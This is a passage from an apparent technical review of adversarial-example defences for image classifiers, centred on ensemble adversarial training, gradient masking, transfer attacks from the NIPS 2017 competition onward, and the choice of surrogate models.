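The rest comes from the shape of the boundary between classes, which adversarial training makes flatter. Decision-based attacks estimate the boundary's direction by treating it as flat. Rahmati and colleagues compared two such attacks that performed almost equally on the ordinary network. On the adversarially trained network, GeoDA, which explicitly assumes a flat boundary, needed much smaller perturbations than the other attack for the same number of queries. White-box attacks benefit as well. DeepFool needed a median of two iterations on the adversarially trained network,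 compared with four on the ordinary one.

SignFlip is also decision-based, and in Djilani and colleagues' tests it succeeded on only 4.29% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The two findings are compatible because a flatter boundary makes the attacker's search more efficient, but the boundary is also much further away, and at 4/255 most searches end before they reach it. Square, the most successful black-box attack in those tests, tries random square-shaped changes and uses the target's scores to decide which to keep, so its examples are coupled to the target. It needs no surrogate or estimate of the boundary's direction.

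## Ensemble adversarial training on ImageNet, 2017

By 2017, attempts to scale multi-step adversarial training to ImageNet had failed, and single-step training led to the degenerate minimum, in which the model weakens the attack instead of learning to resist it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore computed some of the training examples on fixed networks, so that the model in training could not weaken them. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so these examples should also be reasonable substitutes for the worst perturbations against the model itself.

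In ensemble adversarial training, the ensemble is used only to supply adversarial examples during training, and the developer deploys a single network. Tramèr and colleagues also considered training a second network to generate the perturbations, as Wang and Yu later did. Tramèr and colleagues expected this to need careful tuning, because if either network became too strong for the other, training could again reach a similar degenerate minimum.

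### How the training works

The developer starts with a few ordinary networks that have already learned ImageNet, and puts them in a pool together with the network to be trained. For each batch of images, the developer draws one network h_s from the pool at random and uses it to compute Step-LL examples:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(h_s(x), y_LL))

Here y_LL is the class to which h_s assigns the lowest probability for the image, and the minus sign moves the image towards that class. These examples replace half of the batch, and the other half stays clean. The developer then updates only the weights of the network in training and draws h_s again for the next batch.

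Ensemble adversarial training mixes coupled and decoupled examples, because the examples are coupled whenever the network drawn to generate them is the one being trained. With two fixed networks in the pool, a third of the adversarial examples are coupled on average. Half of all training images are clean, so one image in six is coupled and one in three is decoupled. With three fixed networks, the shares are one in eight and three in eight.

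Tramèr and colleagues trained three ImageNet models in this way. The first was an Inception v3 with a fixed Inception v3 and a fixed 50-layer ResNet v2 in its pool. The second was also an Inception v3, and its pool had those two networks and a fixed Inception ResNet v2. The third was an Inception ResNet v2, trained with a fixed Inception v3 and a fixed Inception ResNet v2. Each pool therefore contained a fixed network with the same architecture as the model being trained, which is fairly close to that model for a decoupled source.

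In principle, the method requires less computation than ordinary adversarial training. The gradients of the fixed networks never change, so the developer can compute them for the whole training set in advance, and with n networks in the pool only about one batch in n needs a fresh attack. Tramèr and colleagues skipped this step and kept all the networks in memory, which forced them to use batches of 16 images where Kurakin and colleagues had used 32. Their Inception v3 also took longer to train, needing 280 epochs compared with 187 for the model of Kurakin and colleagues, which they attribute to both the small batches and the harder examples.

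### A bound for attackers not seen in training

Resistance to the networks in the pool is useful only if it carries over to networks outside it. To argue that it does, Tramèr and colleagues borrowed a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from some sources of data and then face data from another. Here the sources are the attacks A₁, …, A_k computed on k fixed networks, and the new data come from a future attack A*. If the training set has N examples, N/k from each source, then with probability at least 1 − p every model h in the class H satisfies

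|R̂(h, A_train) − R(h, A*)| ≤ disc(A_train, A*) + 2R_N(H) + O(√(ln(1/p) / N))

R̂ is the model's average loss on the training examples, and R is its expected loss on the future attacker's examples. R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well models in the class can fit random labels. It shrinks to zero as N grows, and so does the last term. More data does not shrink the discrepancy, which is

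disc(A_train, A*) = (1/k) Σᵢ sup over h₁, h₂ in H of | P_Aᵢ[h₁ = h₂] − P_A*[h₁ = h₂] |

To evaluate the discrepancy, one takes two models, h₁ and h₂, and measures how often they give the same answer on examples from a training attack and on examples from the future attack. The formula takes the difference between these two rates for the pair of models where it is largest, then averages the result over the training attacks. If h₂ is right on every example, its agreement with h₁ equals the accuracy of h₁. A small discrepancy therefore means that a model that is accurate on the training attacks cannot be much less accurate on the future attack. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the training attacks and the future attack should rank models by robustness in a similar way.

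For example, suppose the pool has one fixed network, and two models agree on 90% of that network's adversarial examples but on only 40% of the future attacker's. The discrepancy is then at least 0.5. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, a model with a training loss of 0.05 could have a loss of 0.55 on the future attacker's examples without violating the bound, so the bound would be nearly useless.

In their informal version of the theorem, Tramèr and colleagues require that the future attack be not "much stronger", on average, than the attacks used in training. This assumes more about the attacker than a limit on the perturbation does. The perturbation budget does not appear in the formula. The assumption is that the attacker will not find perturbations that separate models in ways the pool's examples did not. An attacker with a better method of making examples transfer can violate this assumption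 within the same budget. A white-box attacker violates it almost by definition, by searching for inputs on which this one model fails, however well the model handles the pool's examples.

The formal proof also covers only the examples from fixed networks, not the clean images or the coupled examples, although Tramèr and colleagues say that extending it is easy. They did not estimate the discrepancy for ImageNet. It could be large for networks this flexible, because the formula uses the worst pair of models in the class. They accepted that they could not get stronger guarantees at this scale and relied on experiments.

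### Results against transferred attacks

For testing, Tramèr and colleagues kept three networks out of every pool (Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2). They ran five attacks (Step-LL, Step-LL with a random first step, FGSM and two multi-step attacks) on each network and on all three jointly, which gave 20 transferred attacks. The last column of the table gives each model's highest error under any of the 20. All figures are top-1 error rates, and the attacks use a budget of 16/256 on 10,000 test images.

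| Network | Sources of adversarial training examples | Clean | Step-LL on own weights | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
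| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Adding two fixed networks lowered the error under the worst transferred attack by 6.8 percentage points on Inception v3 and 7.5 on Inception ResNet v2, while the clean error rose by 1.6 and 0.4 points. The benefit looks larger when measured by how far the attack raises the error above the clean error. On Inception ResNet v2, that increase was 14.7 points after purely coupled training and 6.8 after ensemble training.

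The gain also held in some variations for which Tramèr and colleagues give no figures. Results were similar with smaller budgets and with Inception ResNet v2 as the attacker's surrogate against both ensemble-trained Inception v3 models. The model trained with two fixed networks also resisted examples computed on the model trained with three. This last test is useful because the held-out networks had no adversarial training, and Djilani and colleagues later found that such surrogates tend to understate what an attacker can do to a robust target.

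Even so, the last column is a mild worst case. It reports the single attack with the highest error over the whole test set, but an attacker might have the best of the 20 attacks for each image. Mamede and colleagues' deepfake experiment shows how much these two measures can differ. The figures also depend on the transfer methods of the time, since FGSM transferred best and the multi-step attacks transferred poorly. After other researchers improved those methods, Tramèr and colleagues revised their paper in 2020 to claim robustness only to the attacks they had tried from the held-out networks, rather than to all attacks from those networks.

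### Did decoupling cost white-box robustness?

The table shows what looks like a trade-off. As fixed networks are added to the pool, Inception v3 does better against transferred examples and worse against Step-LL on its own weights, where its error rises from 26.6% to 30.0% and then 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues describe the ensemble-trained models as more vulnerable to white-box single-step attacks, which is true but incomplete.

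The coupled model's 26.6% error rate is a poor baseline because it resulted from gradient masking. Adding a random first step to the attack raised the error rate to 64.8%, so the model had little robustness for decoupling to reduce.

Tramèr and colleagues report that the random-step and multi-step white-box attacks caused similar error rates on the ensemble-trained models and the coupled model, so both kinds of model fail against a competent white-box attacker. They left out the numbers "for brevity". The error rates can only be roughly similar, because the two-step attack was stronger than the random-step attack on the ensemble-trained models but weaker on the coupled Inception v3. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) also note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of attacks and defences, that the random-step attack gets around ensemble adversarial training.

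Step-LL became more effective because ensemble training reduced masking, as measured by the share of the best loss found that Step-LL reached. On Inception v3, this share was 19% without adversarial training, 7% with purely coupled training, 13% with two fixed networks in the pool, and 18% with three. On Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 17% to 8% with coupled training and rose back to 14% with ensemble training. White-box error rose as the attack recovered, and was highest, at 43.3%, on the Inception v3 model trained with three fixed networks, where Step-LL worked almost as well as on an undefended network.

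It is also the only one of the three ensemble-trained models on which the white-box attack does more damage than the strongest transferred attack, as is normally the case. On the other two, the transferred attack still does slightly more damage, at 34.0% against 30.0% and 27.0% against 26.0%. Some masking probably remains in those two models, although the comparison is not quite fair because it compares one white-box attack with the best of 20 transferred ones.

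Masking does not fully explain the lower error under Step-LL. Step-LL reached nearly the same share of the best loss on the Inception v3 trained with three fixed networks as on the ordinary network, but the error was 43.3% instead of 69.6%. The model had learned some resistance to Step-LL perturbations, but not to stronger ones.

Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how much room an attacker has around each image, by counting perpendicular perturbations that all fool the network. If the loss is nearly linear, with gradient g, the best perturbation raises it by ε‖g‖₁. No set of k perpendicular sign patterns can all match the gradient that well. The most that such a set can achieve is, on average over its construction,

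ε‖g‖₁ / √k

for each pattern. Finding 100 perpendicular perturbations that all work therefore means that about a tenth of the maximum effect was enough to cause an error.

They ran this search on 500 correctly classified images. For the ordinary Inception v3, it found more than 50 adversarial directions around 30% of the images. The coupled model's results were odd at the larger budgets, with no adversarial directions found around about 80% of the images but 90 or more around most of the others. The ensemble-trained model, with two fixed networks in its pool, had many directions around only a small fraction of images. The search follows the network's own gradient, so it misses directions hidden by gradient masking. Finding none around 80% of the images is therefore as likely to be a sign of masking as of robustness. The ensemble-trained model's low counts are easier to believe, although its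 gradients had only partly recovered from masking.

These results also don't fit well with Hwang and colleagues' use of "optimized" and "suboptimal" as synonyms for coupled and decoupled. The coupled Inception v3 made more errors on the supposedly suboptimal Step-LL examples from Inception v4 than on those computed from its own weights. The synonyms are accurate only when the attack is good enough to exploit its access to the weights.

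These results don't show that decoupling preserves white-box robustness, because the ImageNet experiments had no coupled model with real white-box robustness as a baseline. Wang and Yu had one in their CIFAR-10 comparison, where training on fixed examples fell 30 points short of PGD training under the white-box attack. But their version of ensemble training used no coupled examples, so it differs from the mixture used by Tramèr and colleagues. Other researchers later made multi-step training work on ImageNet and obtained models with some white-box robustness. In their 2020 revision, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that this work superseded their own results.

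### The share of coupled examples

Tramèr and colleagues instead attribute the rise in white-box Step-LL error to the smaller number of coupled examples in ensemble training, which gave the models less training against that attack. Between the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 models, the coupled share of the adversarial examples fell from a third to a quarter, and the error rose by 13.3 points.

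The effect seems too large for so small a change. Reducing the share of coupled examples from all to a third had raised the error by only 3.4 points. Over 280 epochs, the model with two fixed networks saw about 47 coupled versions of each training image, and the model with three saw about 35. It would be surprising if losing those 12 raised the error four times as much as the entire earlier reduction.

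Besides having a different coupled share, the second model had an additional fixed network in its pool, Inception ResNet v2, so it trained on more decoupled examples and on a new kind of perturbation. A run with three fixed networks that still drew examples from the current model a third of the time would have separated these effects, but Tramèr and colleagues don't report one.

Their explanation and the one based on masking may both be partly right. A model gains from masking only on coupled examples, because changing its own gradients doesn't make the examples from fixed networks any easier. With fewer coupled examples, the model gains less from masking, and Step-LL becomes a better attack. In that case, the smaller share of coupled examples explains why Step-LL succeeds more often, but the model has not become easier to fool with a stronger attack.

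Tramèr and colleagues conclude from the same two models that their method helps mainly through decoupling and that a greater variety of perturbations adds little. Adding the third fixed network lowered the worst transferred error by only 0.6 points, and with 10,000 test images, each of these error rates is uncertain by about 0.9 points either way. But the first two fixed networks added both variety and decoupling, and the ImageNet results cannot separate their contributions to the initial 6.8-point gain.

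### MNIST and the exception of architecture B

The MNIST experiments provide a little evidence on both questions. Tramèr and colleagues trained four small architectures, A to D, on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3. They trained each architecture in three ways, with purely coupled examples, with one fixed network of the same architecture in the pool, and with three fixed networks of different architectures. For the transferred attacks, they used FGSM and two multi-step attacks, computed on freshly trained copies of all four architectures. Clean error was between 0.7% and 2.6% for all the trained models.

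| Architecture | Sources of adversarial training examples | FGSM on own weights | Worst transferred attack | Average transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Itself | 2.2% | 10.8% | 7.7% |
| A | Itself and one fixed network | 7.0% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| A | Itself and three fixed networks | 5.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| B | Itself | 11.6% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| B | Itself and one fixed network | 10.5% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
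| B | Itself and three fixed networks | 14.0% | 8.8% | 5.1% |
| C | Itself | 3.7% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| C | Itself and one fixed network | 1.9% | 17.2% | 10.7% |
| C | Itself and three fixed networks | 3.6% | 14.5% | 8.4% |
| D | Itself | 25.5% | 32.5% | 23.5% |
| D | Itself and one fixed network | 21.5% | 38.6% | 28.0% |
| D | Itself and three fixed networks | 29.4% | 29.8% | 15.6% |

A smaller share of coupled examples did not always weaken a model against its own FGSM examples. As the share falls from row to row within each architecture, the error in the third column rises and then falls in A, and falls and then rises in the other three.

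The variety of fixed networks seems to matter more here than on ImageNet. Architecture D did worse against transferred examples when trained with one fixed network than with none, and clearly better with three. However, the test favours the versions trained with three, because most of the architectures used to generate the attacks had also supplied training examples, though from different random seeds. Tramèr and colleagues report that robustness also increased against the one architecture that had not supplied training examples.

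Architecture B departs from the pattern, since ensemble training barely changed its average error under transfer. It differs from the others in having input dropout, which deletes a random fifth of the pixels during training. To see whether this was the reason, Tramèr and colleagues removed the dropout layer and trained the same network on its own FGSM examples. The familiar signs of masking appeared:

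| Attack on architecture B after purely coupled training | With input dropout | Without input dropout |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on own weights | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| Random step, then FGSM on own weights | 11.1% | 40.6% |
| Worst transferred FGSM attack | 8.9% | 17.9% |

Without dropout, the network looks more robust to plain FGSM but is much less robust to both of the other attacks. FGSM reached only 1% of the best loss found on this network, compared with 8% on the network with dropout. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that dropout, by deleting random pixels, varies the perturbations in training, much as the fixed networks do.

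Architecture B is good evidence for Tramèr and colleagues' explanation of why decoupling works. Training produced little masking in this architecture, so decoupled examples had little to correct and brought little benefit. It also shows that a developer can sometimes avoid the degenerate minimum while attacking only the current weights. However, the remedy, input dropout, slowed training considerably, gave the other three architectures only a marginal benefit, and was known to hurt accuracy on ImageNet, so they did not use it there.

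### Later tests by other researchers

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, attacked classifiers with AdvGAN, a network trained to produce a perturbation for any input image. In the black-box version, the attacker first trains a local imitation of the target on the target's outputs, then trains the generator to fool the imitation. With a fixed imitation, the attack succeeded on only 30% of MNIST images and 10% of CIFAR-10 images. Updating the imitation as the generator improved raised these rates above 90% and 80%. The examples are decoupled in both cases, but continual updating keeps the imitation closer to the target.

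According to Tramèr and colleagues, this work found that ensemble adversarial training resisted such attacks on both data sets and was often more robust than training on multi-step examples. They could not make that comparison in their own ImageNet experiments because they had no model trained on multi-step examples. The finding agrees with one part of Wang and Yu's CIFAR-10 results, in which training on fixed examples gave more robustness than PGD training to attacks transferred from an undefended surrogate.

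Wang and Yu compared training on fixed examples with their own generator method and found no such advantage for fixed examples. On MNIST, the generator-trained network did better under every attack, white-box or black-box. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it did better under white-box attacks, but the black-box results were mixed. They drew no definitive conclusion about whether training on fixed or changing adversarial examples makes a model more robust to black-box attacks.

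Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, applied a variant of the method to a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They wanted a defence that needs little computation, so they froze a transformer that had learned from unlabelled images with DINO and trained only the final classifier on top of it, using a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes. For each batch, they chose at random between clean images and PGD examples computed on a fixed surrogate model. Unlike Tramèr and colleagues, they used no coupled examples.

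The table gives accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 on a 0–1 pixel scale, close to 8/255. The attacker computed the examples either on the target before it had any defence or on a larger DINO transformer.

| Budget of the training examples | Clean | Examples from the undefended target | Examples from the larger transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
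| 0.001 | 97.3% | 0.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.03 | 93.3% | 98.7% | 66.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 90.1% | 51.6% |

Training with a budget of 0.03 raised average accuracy across eight attacks of various kinds and strengths from 24.0% to 87.3%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by four points. Rando and colleagues judged it the most robust of the defences they compared.

The defended model classified 98.7% of the attacked images correctly but only 93.3% of the clean ones, so the attack made images easier to classify and did not test robustness. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the same symptom, called label leaking, in models trained on single-step examples. The attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a model can learn to recognise the result. Another experiment by Rando and colleagues suggests that something similar happened here. A classifier that they trained only on perturbed images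 got 99.9% of such images right but only 0.6% of clean images, far below the 11% expected from guessing, so it must have relied on traces of the perturbation. Examples from the larger transformer probably carry different traces, which would help explain why accuracy on them was only 66.0%.

Rando and colleagues computed none of these attacks on the defended model, so the results don't show how robust it is to white-box attacks. They also tried coupled training, in which they trained a larger classifier on top of the same frozen transformer with PGD examples computed on the current weights. This worked only for small budgets. At a budget of 0.03, the attack could push images into a region of the transformer's output where the classifier could no longer tell the classes apart. A classifier trained on a fixed surrogate's examples is unlikely to do better, since even one trained directly against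 the attack could not withstand it.

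## Stronger black-box attacks on models trained with decoupled examples

Tramèr and colleagues had measured robustness against 20 specific transferred attacks, so the gain might not hold against other attacks within the same perturbation budget. A public competition soon gave attackers a reason to look for stronger ones.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, which Google Brain organised for NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks or defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 unpublished images with ImageNet labels. For each batch of images, they chose a perturbation budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The attacks could not query the defences, so an attack on an unpublished defence had to rely on transfer.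 The organisers ranked defences by average accuracy over all attacks. After the contest, they also computed each defence's lowest accuracy under any single attack.

The organisers included the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 of Tramèr and colleagues as a baseline. In the first development round it ranked first of 70 submissions, with an average accuracy of 95.3% against the runner-up's 89.9%. It classified 97.9% of the clean images correctly, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by less than three points. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, and most of the final defences built on it. The table shows four results from the final round, which had 107 defences.

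| Final rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denoisers in front of four networks, two of them ensemble-trained | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding in front of the released model | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 24 | Random perturbation in front of the released model | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Released model alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The released model's average fell by 18 points between the two rounds. Attacks improved over that time, and the release also let attackers optimise directly against the model's weights. The 1.9% almost certainly comes from a coupled attack of this kind. The winning attack, for instance, included the released model among the networks it attacked. The final score is therefore poor evidence about black-box robustness, and the first-round score covers only the attacks that teams had ready by August 2017.

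The defence ranked 24th had the best worst-case accuracy. It used the same released weights but randomly perturbed each image before classifying it. An example optimised against the model alone was therefore not optimised against the full defence, so the randomness partly decoupled the attack again. An attacker who knew about the random step could average the gradient over many random draws, so the 53.6% accuracy against the contest's attacks is not guaranteed against later ones.

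The winning defence handled most submitted attacks very well but one of them very badly, a difference that its average result hides. The average also includes targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label and which Kurakin and colleagues found much weaker than attacks that accept any error. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained networks to remove perturbations, using examples from 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterative attacks on groups of models. The team computed these examples before training the denoisers, so the examples were decoupled from the complete defence.

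### Momentum and the transfer attacks that followed

The team that won the defence track also won both attack tracks, using the method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017). Multi-step attacks had transferred badly in the tests of Tramèr and colleagues. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the attack settles on a perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate. Their attack follows a running sum of the gradients from all its steps instead of only the latest gradient, which keeps its direction steadier and helps it move past such peculiarities.

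They tested the attack on all three ensemble-trained ImageNet models released by Tramèr and colleagues. The table gives success rates at a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 images that every network in the study classified correctly without an attack. The six surrogates in the lower rows are four ordinary networks and the two ensemble-trained models other than the target.

| Attack and surrogate | Inception v3, two fixed networks in training | Inception v3, three fixed networks | Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks |
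|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on ordinary Inception ResNet v2 | 13.1% | 12.1% | 7.5% |
| Iterative FGSM on the same surrogate | 8.9% | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| Momentum on the same surrogate | 26.1% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| FGSM on six surrogates | 15.4% | 15.0% | 6.4% |
| Iterative FGSM on six surrogates | 18.6% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Momentum on six surrogates | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |

The FGSM results are consistent with the original evaluation, in which the worst transferred attack made the first model misclassify roughly 14% of the images it had classified correctly. At the same budget, adding momentum to a single-surrogate attack doubled the share of correctly classified images that the model then misclassified, and combining momentum with six surrogates nearly tripled it.

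Training on examples from a fixed network gave only limited protection against stronger attacks that used a network of the same architecture. The second model had trained on Step-LL examples from a fixed Inception ResNet v2, but momentum examples from an ordinary network of that architecture still fooled it on 20.9% of images. The model's third fixed network also brought no visible benefit against the six surrogates. The 2.7-point difference from the first model is within the sampling error for 1,000 images, and the surrogates also differed slightly between the two models.

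Ensemble-trained models still resisted these attacks better than ordinary networks did. When Dong and colleagues attacked three ordinary networks to fool a fourth, the momentum attack succeeded on between 69.6% and 87.9% of images. The ensemble-trained models resisted a clear majority of examples at this budget, even though the attackers had more surrogates, including close relatives of the target. The experiment does not show whether these models kept their lead over purely coupled training, because Dong and colleagues did not use the coupled Inception v3 as a target.

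The models did worse when the attacker could make larger changes to some pixels in exchange for smaller changes to others. Dong and colleagues allowed this by repeating the six-surrogate attack with the perturbation's Euclidean length limited to that of a perturbation that changes every value by 16. The success rates rose to 59.8%, 66.5% and 56.4%. These perturbations lie partly outside the set on which the models had trained, so the increase reflects the changed budget as well as the attack.

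Later methods reduced overfitting by varying the attack's input. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) randomly resizes and pads the image during the attack, so that the perturbation must work on many versions of it. The second-placed defence used much the same operation. With momentum added, the method averaged 73.0% success against top defences and official baselines from the competition, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack. Both attacks used eight surrogates, including networks that the organisers had supplied as baselines, so the averages mix transfer with white-box success. Without momentum, input diversity did better than the winning attack on the top defences but slightly worse on the baselines, which suggests that its benefit is in transfer.

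Translation-invariant attacks, published in 2019, apply the same reasoning to slightly shifted copies of the image. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) instead makes random changes inside the surrogate, which produces many related networks with little computation. Adding this method to the winning attack improved its results on the competition's defences, especially those whose weights the attack had not used.

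Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge in the current abstract of their paper that more elaborate black-box attacks transferred better and reduced their models' accuracy. These attacks used the same pixel budget and familiar architectures, but were still strong enough to undermine the generalisation bound's assumption that future attacks would not be much stronger than those used in training.

### Attackers who can send queries

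Neither the competition nor the ImageNet experiments of Tramèr and colleagues included query attacks, but tests on another adversarially trained network suggest that queries can make black-box attacks much more successful. When Djilani and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on coupled examples, the query attack Square succeeded more than five times as often as the transfer attack LGV. There is little reason to expect an ensemble-trained model to resist query attacks better, since such models are weak against examples optimised on the target itself.

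Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider transfer attacks a more realistic threat than query-based attacks. A company can limit how many queries a user sends, but a transfer attacker only needs to submit the finished adversarial image.

### Defended and undefended surrogates

The attacks on the ensemble-trained models mostly used ordinary networks as surrogates, or mixed ordinary and adversarially trained ones, so they cannot isolate the effect of the surrogate's training. Fenaux and colleagues studied this effect with nine attacks and 181 models, taking the defended models from RobustBench. They used perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They found that attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended, as Djilani and colleagues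 had found on a smaller scale.

On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended surrogate raised the average error of defended targets by 4.61 percentage points. The best attack from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the corresponding factor was 2.15. The average attack on CIFAR-10 raised error by 2.54 points with an undefended surrogate and 9.00 points with a defended one.

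The defended surrogate's robustness seemed to matter little. Fenaux and colleagues took ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least to the most robust, and used each to attack the other defended models. The correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success stayed between -0.5 and 0.5 for every attack. Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but an attacker evidently doesn't need the best defended model available.

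They also used game theory to test whether a developer gains by concealing that a model is defended. If the attacker can choose among all nine attacks, secrecy gains the developer nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. An attacker who switches from undefended to defended surrogates gains 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. Secrecy helps little because a defended surrogate is usually a good choice anyway.

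Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reached a stronger conclusion about surrogates. They trained 36 ImageNet architectures adversarially, then used four small ones as surrogates against eight larger targets, each with and without adversarial training. On average, attacks from adversarially trained surrogates reduced accuracy more, whether or not the target was adversarially trained. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost in each study. For Fenaux and colleagues, the losses are means over nine attacks, with the defended surrogate of median robustness. For Awad and colleagues, they are the differences between the reported clean and attacked accuracies.

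| Surrogate and target | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate, undefended target | 71.4 | 33.2 | 45.4 |
| Defended surrogate, undefended target | 20.9 | 8.2 | 51.7 |
| Undefended surrogate, defended target | 2.5 | 1.7 | 16.2 |
| Defended surrogate, defended target | 9.0 | 4.2 | 51.2 |

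Both studies find that defended surrogates work better against defended targets. They disagree only about undefended targets, where Fenaux and colleagues find defended surrogates far worse and Awad and colleagues find them slightly better. In Awad and colleagues' study, the undefended surrogate still did more damage in five of the 32 combinations with an undefended target, mostly when surrogate and target belonged to the same family, such as a small and a large DenseNet.

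Attacks from one adversarially trained model on another reduced accuracy from about 64% on clean inputs to 13.16%, while attacks on undefended models reduced it from about 78% to 26.58%. Both drops are just over 51 points, but Awad and colleagues call the first case the strongest because its final accuracy was lower.

The budget probably explains much of the disagreement. Awad and colleagues trained their models at 2/255 but attacked at 16/255. When the attack budget is close to a robust surrogate's training budget, the attack finds few perturbations that harm even the surrogate, so it has little to transfer. A much larger budget overcomes the surrogate's defence, and the attack can then exploit features that the surrogate shares with other networks. Awad and colleagues found that adversarial training had shifted the most influential pixels from fine texture to parts of the object, such as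 an ostrich's head and legs. Changes to those parts should affect many networks.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) provides some evidence for this, with attacks at both budgets. At 16/255, plain PGD examples made on a robust Swin-B transformer fooled four ordinary networks on 78.5% of images on average, while those made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three others on only 6.2%. At 4/255, PGD examples made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images. The tests differ in architecture as well as budget, so they don't isolate the effect of budget.

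Transfer success also depends on the attack. Awad and colleagues tested transfer with only one, a momentum attack guided by the pixels that most influence the surrogate's answer. OPS is an attack designed for transfer and one of the nine in Fenaux and colleagues' study. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests at 16/255, it reached a 95.5% success rate from an ordinary ConvNeXt-B, higher than PGD achieved from the robust Swin-B. With a suitable attack, an ordinary surrogate can therefore be the better choice against ordinary targets, even at this large budget. It is safe to assume that defended surrogates transfer better only when the target is also defended.

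### Weaknesses shared within a family of defences

Wang, Zheng and colleagues doubt that success at 16/255 demonstrates transfer, because a perturbation that large might damage the image enough to confuse any classifier, whether or not the networks share a weakness. They therefore prefer 4/255 and count only images that every model under comparison classifies correctly without an attack. However, size alone was not enough in their own PGD results, where 16/255 perturbations made with the ordinary ResNet-50 almost never fooled other models. Perturbations from robust surrogates might still damage the content of the image in a way that would mislead most classifiers.

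At 4/255, PGD attacks transferred among four robust classifiers with an average success rate of 5.8%, and the more elaborate OPS attack reached 5.9%. These rates are low, but even white-box PGD succeeded on only 14.2% to 42.0% of images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues checked whether the classifiers were sensitive in the same places by marking each pixel value according to whether raising it increased the loss, lowered it or had almost no effect. The resulting maps were similar between robust networks but had almost nothing in common between ordinary ones. This fits the earlier explanation that attacks transfer because gradients are aligned.

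They conclude that an attacker who breaks one defence may also break similar ones. For robust classifiers the evidence so far is modest, since most transferred examples failed. Examples transferred much better between purifiers, which, like the denoiser that won in 2017, try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues optimised examples through a single purifier and tested them on eight others, including simple filters, image compression and methods based on diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise). At 4/255 the attack succeeded on 58.0% to 96.2% of images, depending on the purifier.

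Those examples were only partly decoupled, because the attacker and all the targets used the same ResNet-50 behind the purifier. A real attacker might not have the classifier's weights. Even with a shared classifier, the choice of purifier accounted for most of the transfer to DiffPure, a diffusion purifier. Examples optimised through a simple averaging filter fooled the classifier behind DiffPure on only 7.4% of images, compared with 63.6% for examples optimised through the original surrogate.

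The same pattern appeared in systems that answer questions about images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed only the network that processes the image. Examples computed on the system with the ordinary network almost never fooled systems with a robust one. Between two of the robust networks, FARE and SimCLIP, transfer was almost as effective as a white-box attack. Examples computed on the FARE system fooled the SimCLIP system on 11.6% of images, compared with 12.8% for examples computed on the SimCLIP system itself.

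## PubDef: training only against public models

Most surrogates in the attacks above were models that anyone could download. PubDef, which Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *PUBDEF* (2023), trains a classifier to resist adversarial examples computed on such public models. Ensemble adversarial training computed some of its examples on the network being trained, but a PubDef developer can compute all of them before training starts. The weights being trained don't affect the examples, so the method is purely decoupled, and it does not try to stop white-box attackers.

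### The threat model

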